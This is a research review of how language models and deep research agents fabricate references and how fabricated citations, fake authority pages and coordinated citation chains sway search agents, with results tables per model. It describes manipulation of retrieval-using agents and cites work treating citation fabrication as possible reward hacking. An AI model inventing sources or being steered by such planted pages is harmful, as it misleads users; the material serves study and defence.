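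In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that ten systems cited in response to DeepResearch Bench, the question set that Zhu and colleagues also used. Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of the links failed to open. The researchers counted a dead address as invented if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy of the page, which gave rates of 3.0% to 13.3%. Some of those addresses may have led to real pages that the archive never saved.

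Deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models that ran a simpler search, but the first figure covers only two agents. Gemini's agent invented 13.3% of its links, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems. The gap therefore reflects Gemini's agent more than deep research in general.

In a second test, three models answered experts' questions in 32 fields and cited 168,021 web addresses, 8.2% of which failed to open. The failure rate was 5.4% in business, 11.4% in theology, and 17.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers on healthcare and medicine.

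All these figures miss the other two failures, because a working link to an unrelated page counts as a success. A dead link is also weak evidence that a document is fabricated, since real pages disappear. About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's agent had once worked.

Academic references can be much less reliable. In *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), 13 models generated citations in various research fields and invented between 14% and 95% of them. Asking for sources can itself cause fabrication. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to 15 versions of open-weight models, with and without a request for citations. The request sharply raised the rate of fabricated citations in models trained further as assistants. It had no such effect on base models, which have only learned to continue text. Three of them fabricated less when asked for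 citations, and one fabricated more. The change in the fabrication rate differed by 41.5 percentage points between the two groups. Someone who asks an assistant for a well-referenced article may therefore publish invented references without meaning to deceive.

### References that got past expert reviewers

People also miss invented references, even in fields where they are experts. GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. It found 100 fabricated references in 53 of them, although three to five reviewers had read each paper. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorted the 100 references by their most obvious failure, and then by a second one.

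| What was wrong with the reference | Main failure | Second failure |
|---|---|---|
| Everything about it was invented | 66 | 1 |
| It mixed real and invented details | 27 | 3 |
| Its identifier led to an unrelated real work | 4 | 29 |
| It contained unfilled placeholders | 2 | 4 |
| Its title was plausible but did not exist | 1 | 63 |

About a third of the references had a working identifier that belonged to a different paper. One cited an article on training models with few examples and named five researchers as its authors, but it gave the number of a real preprint with a different title and different authors. Ansari argues that such links are especially misleading because a reviewer who clicks on one sees a genuine paper and may not check further.

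That is plausible, but the study can't show that any reviewer clicked. The reviewers also missed a reference whose author was listed as "Firstname Lastname", which suggests that many of them never looked closely at the reference list. Xu and colleagues surveyed 97 researchers, and 76.7% of those who reviewed papers said they did not check references thoroughly.

Ansari was the only coder and gave every reference both a main and a second failure. This method guaranteed another finding that Ansari emphasizes, that every reference failed in at least two ways. The counts also leave out real works cited for claims they don't support, because GPTZero's tool looked for references that it could not match to a real source. Such citations may be more common than the other failures, but we can't tell from these data.

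One invented reference had already appeared in an early version of another paper and was later removed. Ansari suspects that a language model learned it from that version and reproduced it. An invented reference starts to look established once a second document repeats it, as a claim does when several documents cite one another.

The reviewers' failure shows that experts can miss a false reference, but not that the references made anyone believe the papers. Testing whether they did requires comparing the same claim with and without a reference, which two research teams have done with language models.

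### False claims with named sources

An early test, FalseCite, seemed to confirm that a citation makes a false claim more persuasive. In *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*, Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) collected 82,000 false claims about popular culture, history, politics and science. They presented each claim alone, then with a randomly chosen source, and then with a source that suited its subject. For example, they attributed the claim that the Backstreet Boys formed in 1998 to experts at PopCulture.com. The table gives the share of responses that a judge, GPT-4.1, marked as containing false information.

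| Model | No source | Random source | Source that suits the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.0% | 63.6% | 61.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 53.3% | 45.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 62.5% | 77.9% | 70.8% |

The increases are large, but random sources oddly had more effect than suitable ones in all three models. A medical journal is a poor authority on boy bands, so citing one should have had less effect on a model that trusted citations.

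The way responses were judged may explain this. The judge, GPT-4.1, could not look anything up. It was told to assess the claim and not the citation, but Mao and colleagues found that it still marked responses as false when they contained a wildly implausible source. It could therefore have counted a response as an error because it repeated a mismatched source. The judge was also right only 75.2% of the time on a standard test of such errors. FalseCite probably overstates how far citations persuaded these models, though it is hard to tell by how much.

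It also contains no true claims. If a citation makes claims more believable to a model, one would expect the model to accept more true claims as well as more false ones. If the model instead accepts more false claims and fewer true ones, the citation is doing something other than making claims more believable.

### True claims with fabricated citations

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) uses a test called AuthorityBench, which combines true or false claims with real or fabricated citations. Each of the four combinations has about 55,000 prompts, for a total of 220,564. The claims cover general knowledge, science, law and medicine, and each citation gives an author, a venue such as a journal, and a year. The researchers also presented every claim without a citation to measure how often each model made mistakes without one.

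Three models received the full set of prompts and four received a balanced sample of 15,000. Another language model, Qwen3-8B, then marked each response as right or wrong. It was given the correct answer and details of the cited source.

| Model | Errors on true claims with a fabricated citation | Change from no citation, in points | Errors on false claims with no citation | Effect of a fabricated citation on false claims |
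|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | +22.3 | 39.9% | Fewer errors, by 13.9 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 37.3% | +19.6 | 21.0% | Fewer errors |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | +15.0 | 17.0% | Fewer errors, by 6.5 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | +10.2 | 11.2% | More errors, by 4.6 points at most |
| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6% | +3.8 | 21.5% | More errors, by 4.6 points at most |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1% | +3.7 | 42.2% | More errors, by 4.6 points at most |
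| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3% | +3.2 | 19.4% | No clear change |

With fabricated citations, all seven models made more errors on true claims, by 3.2 to 22.3 points, while Llama, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 made fewer errors on false claims. If the citations simply made claims more believable, errors would have fallen on true claims and risen on false ones.

A model that accepts fewer claims, true or false, when they carry citations would produce this pattern. For example, a model might accept 80 of 100 true claims and 40 of 100 false ones, making 20 errors on the true claims and 40 on the false. If citations led it to accept 15 fewer of each, it would make 35 errors on the true claims and 25 on the false. The total would still be 60, but the model would reject more claims of both kinds. Llama's results look much like this. Adding a made-up study to a false claim makes such a model less likely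 to accept it.

Suspicion can't explain why some models made more errors on both true and false claims. Perhaps the citation distracted them, or they accepted some false claims because of it and rejected some true ones for other reasons. The increases on false claims were small.

For two of the models, it is not certain whether a fabricated citation raised or lowered the error rate on false claims. Khurana and colleagues measure some changes from a model's overall error rate and others from its error rate on the same kind of claim, and they don't make clear which they used for false claims. If they used the overall rate, Claude Haiku 4.5 made slightly more errors on false claims with a fabricated citation than without one, and Gemma 3 4B made fewer. Llama and GPT-5.4 mini made fewer errors with the citation whichever rate was used.

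Gemma 3 4B was wrong about 42.2% of false claims with no citation, compared with 24.1% of true claims with a fabricated one. DeepSeek V3.2 also did worse on uncited false claims. These figures, which are the researchers' own, contradict their statement that every model did worst on true claims with fabricated citations.

### Was it wrong to be suspicious?

Khurana and colleagues conclude that authority pressure makes models deny correct facts, but the data fit at least as well with the explanation that models are objecting to the fabricated sources. Suppose a prompt cites an invented 2014 article for the true claim that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. A model that replies "this is incorrect" may be objecting to the article, but the test would still count the reply as an error about the fact.

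Mismatched citations make that reading more likely. In every condition, half of the citations came from a different field than the claim. DeepSeek V3.2 was wrong on 7.0% of legal claims with legal citations and 35.7% of those with citations from other fields. Only for legal claims did mismatched citations raise errors in all seven models, though several models showed the same effect in other fields.

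The problem is most serious for general knowledge, where error rates were also highest. With fabricated citations, Llama misjudged 77.9% of the true claims and Claude Haiku 4.5 misjudged 77.4%. These claims come from Wikipedia and had no academic sources, so the researchers took the "real" citations from science, law and medicine. It is reasonable for a model to doubt a legal citation attached to a fact about a film.

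Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models. For GPT-5.4 mini, the increase was 15.6 points, compared with 19.6 for fabricated citations, so most of the effect didn't depend on whether the cited work existed. But "real" means only that the work exists. Half of the citations came from another field, so many must not have supported the claim. AuthorityBench therefore mostly compares different kinds of bad citation and can't show how models respond to good ones.

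### Famous journals and short citations

A journal's prestige made almost no difference. The researchers sorted 480 venues into four tiers of prestige and used them in fabricated citations. Error rates differed by only 0.5 to 3.7 points between tiers, and they did not rise or fall steadily with prestige in any model.

This is some of the only evidence on whether a fabricator gains by using a famous name that a model already knows, and it suggests not, at least when the name appears only in a citation. That seems to conflict with the preference for institutions and large newspapers that Schuster and colleagues found, but their models had to choose between two sources, whereas each claim here had a single citation. A famous journal would also have little chance to help if a citation mainly arouses suspicion.

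The wording of the citation mattered more than the author's apparent nationality, which had no consistent effect, or the age of the cited work, which changed error rates by 2 points at most. Error rates varied by 4 to 17 points between citation formats, depending on the model. Opening with "According to" and the source was one of the two most harmful formats in five models. Giving only an author's name and a year was the least harmful in six.

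AuthorityBench and FalseCite found opposite effects when false claims came with citations. In FalseCite, citations raised GPT-4o-mini's error rate by nearly 40 points, while in AuthorityBench they lowered the error rate of GPT-5.4 mini, a later small model from the same company. The two tests used different prompts and different judges, either of which could account for much of the gap. The models' age is a weaker explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, showed the largest fall of all.

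In both tests, a language model judged the responses without being able to look up sources. Two people labelled 1,500 of the AuthorityBench responses and agreed 90.7% of the time, which shows that the labels were fairly clear but not how often the judge was right. More importantly for search agents, each citation appeared in the prompt beside a single claim, with no document to read and no opposing source. A model might treat a reference differently when it appears in a two-page report that also explains how the harbour board established the date.

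Tests on whole documents have been inconclusive. Wan, Wallace and Klein found that references did not make a model more likely to adopt a web page's answer, while Aggarwal and colleagues found that citations got pages more space in AI answers. Zhu and colleagues did not test reference lists separately from length and detail.

### A link or a number on its own

No published experiment appears to have tested identifiers alone, by adding or removing only a DOI, file number or link in a false document and measuring whether a model favored that document over a genuine one. The citations in AuthorityBench have no such identifiers.

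*Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest test with retrieved documents. It added made-up Wikipedia or Twitter links to genuine passages and checked whether the model's answers changed. When the passage contained the right answer, Mistral-7B's answer stayed right or stayed wrong in 92% to 95% of cases. In the rest, new correct answers and new errors nearly cancelled out. A Twitter link raised accuracy by about 1 point and a Wikipedia link by almost nothing, so Wikipedia's better reputation gave it no advantage.

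GPT-4o was also fairly stable. Its result stayed the same in 89% of cases with a Twitter link, even though Yang and colleagues had picked those cases because the link had changed the results of two smaller models. However, every passage was genuine and the model saw only one at a time, so it had no passages to choose between and a link had little opportunity to affect its result.

Links also had little influence in a test of models as judges. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, asked six models to pick the better of two answers, then added a fake citation to one answer and asked again. Models sometimes choose differently when the same question is repeated, so the citation's effect has to be measured against a plain repeat. ChatGPT made the same choice 90.6% of the time on a plain repeat and 66.2% of the time after the fake citation. GPT-4-Turbo's rate barely changed,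 from 85.6% to 84.6%.

The fake citations took the form of a web address, a book reference or a quotation. Web addresses affected the choices least in all six models. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is because addresses are short and familiar. Book references and quotations also contain more, since a book reference gives an author, a title and a page number, and a quotation adds words that seem to support the answer. In AuthorityBench, the bare name and year likewise had the least effect. A reference's effect may therefore depend on what it appears to contain, and a code or an address may add little. But neither test involved a model deciding which of two conflicting documents to believe.

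Four versions of the lighthouse report could test this directly. One would have no file number. The others would have a number that leads nowhere, the number of the dredging file, or the number of a real lighthouse file that doesn't mention 1887. A model that only reads text can't tell these numbers apart, so all three should make the report more believable by the same amount or not at all. A search agent with access to the archive could look them up, and differences in how much it believed the three versions would show whether it had.

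*CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) provides a method for such a test. It recorded real searches by an agent using GPT-5.4, changed one document in the record, and had the model write its final answer again with everything else unchanged. It used this method to compare structured text with plain prose in 113 pairs of documents that supported the same fact. Structured text increased a document's citations by an average of 0.50 per answer but did not clearly affect whether the model cited it at all.

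To test identifiers, a researcher would need many pairs of documents that disagree. When Selvam and Ghosh reran the same material, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a document changed. If a file number shifted belief by only a few points, a small experiment could easily miss it.

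## What happens when false documents support one another?

Suppose a search about the lighthouse returns four pages. The invented harbour-board report, a local-history blog and a forum thread all give the date as 3 October 1887, and only the council's page disagrees. How much the agreement supports 1887 depends on where the blogger and the forum member got the date. If each found it in a different old newspaper, the pages support one another, but if both took it from the report, there is only one source for the date even though three pages give it.

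### Three reports or one

Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 10% chance that 1887 is the right date, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that a page giving this date is three times as likely to appear if the date is right as if it is wrong. Reading one such page should triple the odds to 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%.

If the three pages are independent, each one triples the odds, which rise from 1 to 9 to 27 to 9, a probability of 75%. But if the blogger and the forum member copied the report, their pages would give 1887 whether or not the report was right. Only the report then changes the odds, to 3 to 9, and the probability stays at 25%.

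*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the general rule in logarithms:

log(final odds) = log(starting odds) + the sum of log[P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false)]

The terms add up like this only if the reports are independent given the truth. This means that someone who already knew the real date would learn nothing about errors in the other reports from an error in one. If the reports are perfectly correlated, any number of them provides only as much evidence as one.

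Many reports fall between these extremes. A journalist might start from the harbour-board report but also phone the board. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) models such cases as several reports that pass on a claim from one source. The source may be wrong, and each report adds some errors of its own. Dependence ranges from 0, where the reports' errors are unrelated, to 1, where the reports are exact copies. The table applies this model to the lighthouse, assuming that each report is right 75% of the time.

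| Dependence between the three reports | Factor by which they multiply the odds | Probability of 1887 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 27 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 6.1 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 31% |
| 1 (copies) | 3 | 25% |

Even modest shared error removes most of the value of agreement. All four rows also assume honest reports. A fabricator would write 1887 whatever the real date was, so a reader who knew about the fabrication would leave the odds at 1 to 9, no matter how many pages repeated the date.

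A document's independence also depends on the claim. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the number of documents a search returns from the number of separate origins behind a particular claim. If the blogger copied the reopening date from the report but measured the tower in person, the blog is independent evidence for the height but not for the date.

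*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) traces this question to philosophical work from 2002 by Olsson, and by Bovens and Hartmann, on when agreement between witnesses is real corroboration.

### One false page or three

SearchGEO, a test by Chen and colleagues, shows how search agents respond when false pages agree. Its 44 questions are split equally among health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each asks for advice that could include a recommendation, such as which supplements help with type 2 diabetes. For each question, the researchers invented a product or service and measured how often the agent recommended it.

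Thirteen models answered every question seven times, once with only genuine search results and six times with some form of manipulation. Each search returned up to ten results, mostly from a stored set of real Google results, with the false pages at the top. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the false pages, and people edited them to remove signs of their common origin. GPT-5.4-mini also judged the answers, and it counted a recommendation as a successful manipulation even if the answer added a caution such as "consult your doctor". When all the results were genuine, none of the 572 answers recommended an invented target.

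Three of the six manipulations hid text in a page or altered only its snippet, and they rarely worked. The other three concern authority and agreement:

- **Forged authority.** One page that looked like an institutional or expert source replaced the top result. On average, this succeeded in 14.2% of cases.
- **Apparent consensus.** Three pages of different kinds, such as an institutional brief, a news article and a forum thread, replaced the top three results. All three supported the target and none mentioned the others. This succeeded in 24.8% of cases.
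- **Citation chain.** Three pages again replaced the top three results, but this time one was an authoritative source, the second was a review that cited it, and the third was a forum thread that cited both. This succeeded in 37.2% of cases.

These figures don't establish that authority is the weakest cue and citation chains the strongest, because forged authority used one false page and the other two conditions used three. The extra pages also pushed out two more genuine results, so the rise from 14.2% to 24.8% doesn't show that agreement is a stronger cue than authority.

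Apparent consensus and the citation chain used the same number of pages, but they had other differences besides the links. Every chain started from a page designed to look authoritative, and the mix of page types also differed. Chen and colleagues suggest that most models need an authority as well as agreement before they endorse an unfamiliar product. The 12.4-point gap could come from the authoritative page, the citations or both.

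This leaves the effect of the citation links unknown, and nobody seems to have compared the same three false pages with and without them. A careful reader should give linked pages less weight than unlinked ones, because the links show that the pages depend on one another. If models did the same, adding links would make false pages less successful. The SearchGEO averages suggest the opposite, but the authoritative page could be masking such an effect.

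The chain's advantage also varied by subject. In consumer technology, the chain's success rate was 65.7%, compared with 38.5% for apparent consensus. The rates were 23.1% and 8.4% in health, 18.2% and 10.5% in finance, and 42.0% for both in law.

### From no endorsements to three in four

The averages combine very different models. Each percentage for a single model rests on 44 answers, so one answer is worth 2.3 points.

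| Model | Forged authority (one page) | Apparent consensus (three pages) | Citation chain (three pages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 6.8% | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.1% | 2.3% | 29.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
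| Qwen3.6-Plus | 13.6% | 29.5% | 40.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 25.0% | 29.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |

Kimi K2.6 recommended the target 13 times when the pages formed a chain, but only once when three unlinked pages agreed. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the opposite pattern, recommending it slightly more often when the unlinked pages agreed. Chen and colleagues propose that an obvious claim to authority prompts a model to check, while plain agreement does not raise suspicion. That may be right, but the difference was only three answers for one of these Gemini models and one for the other. Gemini 3.5 Flash recommended the target much more often with the chain, so the opposite pattern does not hold across Gemini models.

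The two models at the top of the table resisted in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 pointed out that some results might be coordinated, then answered from the others. GPT-5.4-mini rarely ran a second search, and the researchers suspect it relied on prior knowledge.

GPT-5.4-mini did badly in a further test, possibly because it had little prior knowledge to use. Chen and colleagues asked models for add-ons that give an AI agent new abilities, and three false pages supported the same nonexistent add-on. GPT-5.4-mini accepted it in 17 of 18 cases and the larger GPT-5.5 in 16. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never accepted it, but also rejected some genuine software. A model's resistance to false agreement about VPNs or supplements is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on a newer subject.

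### Answers that moved without endorsing

An answer can treat an invented product too favourably without recommending it. To measure this, Chen and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 1. An answer scored 0 if it matched a reference answer, 0.25 if it mentioned the product neutrally, 0.5 if it offered the product as one option with reservations, and 1 if the product replaced the correct advice. The researchers then subtracted the score the same model received when all the results were genuine.

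In the citation-chain condition, 54 of the 359 answers that did not endorse the target (15.0%) moved at least 0.3 towards it. The share was 8.8% for apparent consensus and 9.6% for forged authority.

Some of these shifts are probably noise. Hidden commands almost never led to an endorsement and, on average, moved the remaining answers slightly away from the target, yet 2.5% of those answers still crossed the 0.3 threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed a target, and its rate of shifts this large was only slightly higher, at 3.0%. The scores also sometimes conflicted with the endorsement judgments. In every condition, at least one answer judged not to endorse the target had moved by 0.88 or more, although a score that high should mean that the target was the main recommendation. The higher rate for citation chains is harder to dismiss as noise, and it suggests that counting only endorsements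 misses part of their effect.

### Distinct pages and copies of one page

Three pages that make the same claim might work better than one because they look like three sources, or because the model reads the claim three times. Chen and colleagues tested both possibilities on Gemini 3 Flash. In the apparent-consensus condition, the success rate was 39% with one page, 55% with two distinct pages and 77% with three. Citation chains showed a similar rise. The success rate stayed about the same with one, two or three copies of a single authoritative page.

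The position of the false pages made no clear difference. Three agreeing pages succeeded 77.3% of the time at the top of the results, 63.6% in the middle and 76.7% at the bottom, but chance could easily produce this variation.

By the odds calculation, Gemini 3 Flash was right to ignore the copies, but it wrongly treated the distinct pages as independent when one team had produced all of them to promote the same product. The comparison is imperfect because the copied page was an institutional source while the distinct pages were a mixture, and it covers only one model.

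Schuster and colleagues found something that looks like the opposite. Their models usually preferred a government agency's table to a social media user's, so the researchers gave the social media side more support in three ways and measured how far the preference moved:

| Support for the social media side | Average change in preference | Which side the models then preferred |
|---|---|---|
| The same table twice, from two users | 33.9 points | Social media |
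| One table that names both users | 6.2 points | Government |
| The same table twice, from one user | 30.0 points | Social media |

Repeating the text swayed these models, while the number of supporters hardly mattered. Showing the fact twice with only one supporter (third row) reversed the preference in all 13 models, but showing it once with two supporters (second row) had little effect.

### Why copies mattered in one test and not in the other

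The two tests used different tasks. Schuster and colleagues made models choose between two equally plausible facts, so even a slight preference for repeated text would show up. In SearchGEO, the model wrote a full answer from about ten results, most of them about real products, and a copy counted only if it turned the answer into a recommendation. Schuster and colleagues also used older and often much smaller models.

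Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) help sort out these explanations in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*. They gave four models news reports from invented outlets and asked whether the claim in them was true. The table shows how often each model accepted 80 false claims about invented people. Without a report, no model accepted more than 1% of these claims.

| What the model read | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
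|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three differently worded reports from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved much like Gemini 3 Flash in SearchGEO. Copies did not significantly raise its acceptance, but three different wordings persuaded it every time. The two small models gave far more weight to copies, at least when the copies came from different outlets. So SearchGEO and Schuster and colleagues probably disagree partly because they tested different models.

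Differences between the models can't fully explain the different results, because both studies tested Llama 3.2 3B. In the test by Schuster and colleagues, it favoured a fact that the same user repeated. Here it accepted none of the claims that a single outlet repeated. Repetition seems able to affect which of two conflicting facts a model chooses without being enough to make the same model call a claim true.

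More copies did not always increase acceptance. With ten copies from ten outlets, acceptance fell to 44% for Llama 3.2 3B and 50% for phi4. When identical reports carried the names of Reuters, AP and BBC News, phi4 accepted 55% of the claims and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 50%, both less than with invented outlets. Metales and colleagues suggest that identical text from three rival news organisations may itself look suspicious.

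Different wording is weak evidence that reports are independent, since anyone can reword a report, but it seems to be what the stronger models respond to. Two other studies are consistent with this. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models give an exact repetition much less weight than a first report. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), which used text from real web pages, found that paraphrases with no new information can still influence a model's answer. Opposing evidence weakened this effect but did not remove it, and larger models changed their answers less.

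### When the first document is enough

In the open deep research systems that Zhu and colleagues tested, two extra false papers raised adoption only from 54.7% to 61.0%. Distinct sources had a much larger effect in SearchGEO, and the difference needs explaining.

One reason may be the kind of claim. SearchGEO tests models on recommendations, and it is sensible to consider how many people recommend a product. An unknown brand with one favourable page competes with real brands that have several. But a report writer will often cite a single paper for a research finding. The false papers were also more alike than the SearchGEO pages, with the same format and supporting facts, so a second paper may have looked less like new evidence.

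In some tests, models accepted so many claims after reading one document that more documents could add little. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of claims on the basis of one report, and the small model that Yu and colleagues tested accepted 88.1% with one fabricated article. This can't explain a plateau near 60%, because adoption reached 85.5% when Zhu and colleagues supplied the false papers just before the system wrote its report. Adoption was only 40.5% when the papers were available before the research began and 44.2% when they arrived partway through. The system must therefore have dropped many false claims before it wrote the report, and extra papers did little to prevent this. Gemini Deep Research is the exception, as three papers doubled its adoption rate.

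A long research process can also hide that several findings share an origin. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) studied agents that drew conclusions from the same feed. The group accepted a rumour more than half of the time, whether the agents took a majority vote or another model reviewed their conclusions with access to the original material. Once each agent has written its own summary, it is easier to see that the summaries agree than that they all come from one feed.

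### When the common origin is visible

In most of these tests, the documents did not state that they shared an origin. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested what happens when they do. (A different Zhang led the WARP study.) In its scenarios, sources disagree about a fact, and messengers pass on records from the original observers. This let the researchers add a message, a messenger or a new record separately and measure how often the model changed its choice.

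Repeating a message changed Qwen3.5-27B's choice by 2.0 percentage points, and adding a second messenger with the same record changed it by 5.7 points. Giving the second messenger a separate record changed the choice by a further 58.7 points, although the number of messages and messengers stayed the same. The effect of the separate record was 75.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 42.3 points for GPT-6 Sol.

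This result separates the number of sources from their independence more clearly than any so far. It shows that models can discount shared evidence when the text states where that evidence came from, but they don't do so consistently. In another part of the same study, which also varied the sources' past reliability and the quality of the evidence, whether the records were separate changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 0.7 points.

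Recent models can also calculate how strongly a set of reports supports a claim. Shao and colleagues told models how reliable the reports were and how much they depended on one another, then asked for a probability. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right answer. Telling them to count each source only once made their answers worse, because they then discarded good evidence. The same instruction improved the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5's answers when the reports were complete copies, so the model must have been misjudging the copies without it.

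A model can also overreact when told that reports share an origin. When Metales and colleagues added a note that three identical reports all reprinted one wire story, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims. It had accepted 64% of them when given a single report, and it should have treated the three reports as one. It also rejected every true claim that carried the note. The model apparently treated the note as a warning about the story, not as a reason to count the reports as one source. Llama 3.2 3B and phi4 accepted about as many claims with the note as without it.

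Even a model that can work out the origin of a document may fail to use that knowledge. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested this with genuine medical papers in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*. In one test, GPT-5.5 read a report of a clinical trial of the migraine drug erenumab and had to say which of two other papers came from a different trial. It answered correctly all 10 times. When it had to combine the evidence in a separate task, it counted a second paper from the first trial as independent confirmation all 5 times. The same thing happened with two other sets of trials. Three sets is a small sample, but the model made this error even though the papers weren't written to mislead and their text contained the information needed to link them.

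Ordinary web pages often lack that information. In a sample of 200,000 news articles from 2017 to 2019, Metales and colleagues matched 18.9% to a near-copy from another outlet. Most of these matches resulted from shared wire stories, common ownership or syndication. Their text-matching software linked 92% of lightly edited copies to the originals, but none of the 200 that a language model had reworded. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* points out that the same visible text can fit different origins, and that no method can then recover the true one from the text alone. If the blogger and the forum member never mention the harbour-board report, a search agent may be unable to tell from their pages that both took the date from it.

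## Why do models respond to cues that are easy to fake?

A search agent that can't trace the lighthouse date to its origin has to judge the harbour-board report by what is on the page, all of which is easy to fake. Models may still rely on cues such as exact dates and file numbers because these used to be informative. Finding them once took effort, so documents that included them may have been right more often, and a model trained on those documents could have learned to associate such details with accuracy.

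### What a cue is worth

Suppose 60% of true documents on a subject carry a file number, but only 10% of false ones do. A reader who starts with 1 to 1 odds that a document is true should multiply them by 60/10 = 6 on seeing a file number. The odds become 6 to 1, or a probability of 86%. If forgers copy the cue until 60% of false documents carry it too, the factor falls to 60/60 = 1 and the probability stays at 50%.

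| False documents that carry a file number | Chance that a document with one is true | Chance that a document without one is true |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 31% |
| 30% | 67% | 36% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 40% | 80% |

In the last row, forgers use file numbers more often than honest authors do, so a file number is now a reason to doubt the report. The same could easily happen with exact dates, which a forger can always invent. But a model that learned the factor of 6 in training would still treat the report as 86% likely to be true.

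The idea that language models learned to trust cues in this way is conjecture. No published study appears to have measured how often true and false documents in the training data carry each cue, and the models' behaviour only partly fits the explanation. Their preference for government agencies and large newspapers is consistent with it. But a model that had learned which references usually accompany true claims should also respond to a journal's prestige, which made almost no difference in AuthorityBench.

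The evidence is better for retrievers, the models that score documents against a question, because researchers can retrain them and see what changes.

### Retrievers and machine-written text

In 2024, Dai and colleagues reported that retrievers often rank a passage rewritten by a language model above the human original, even when both have the same meaning. This "source bias" could help fabricated documents get retrieved, since language models can write them easily.

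Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, proposed that retrievers favour predictable text. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and machine-written text usually has low perplexity. The researchers had Llama 2 rewrite documents at several temperature settings, which control how random the wording is. Lower temperatures produced more predictable text, which the retriever ANCE scored as more relevant. The correlation between perplexity and relevance score was stronger than −0.8 in all three datasets, but the researchers calculated it from averages, which hide the variation among individual documents.

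They also tried to estimate the causal effect of perplexity on relevance scores. The effect was negative and statistically significant in 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset. Their method compares human and machine versions of documents and attributes the difference in scores to perplexity. If rewriting also changes vocabulary or structure in ways that affect the scores, the method wrongly attributes those effects to perplexity.

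A more direct test gave little support to the perplexity explanation. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, checked whether a retriever gave the higher score to the version of a passage that was more predictable to it. If perplexity drove the bias, predictability and score should favor the same version well over half the time. Agreement was near or below 50%, and only 42.2% for the retriever Contriever on a set of scientific claims.

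Xion and Nejdl reproduced source bias in four retrievers trained on MS MARCO, a large set of search questions with passages that people had marked as relevant. To test whether this training caused the bias, they compared versions of the same retrievers that had been trained differently. The table shows how often Contriever ranked the relevant passage first for questions from Natural Questions, when searching a combined collection of human and machine versions.

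| Training of Contriever | Human version came first | Machine version came first |
|---|---|---|
| No relevance labels | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| MS MARCO | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| Natural Questions, human-written passages | 41.7% | 14.6% |
| Natural Questions, machine-written passages | 22.1% | 36.7% |

The same retriever can therefore favour either kind of text, depending on its training. The other retrievers were less consistent. After training on MS MARCO, Contriever and the others favoured machine-written text in seven of eight tests, but in three of the eight that preference had been stronger before this training.

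Training on MS MARCO can teach retrievers to prefer machine-written text, even though most of the collection is human writing. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*. They found that the passages marked as relevant were more predictable than the rest of the collection and used slightly rarer words. Machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways, so a retriever that learned to use these qualities as signs of relevance would also favour machine-written text.

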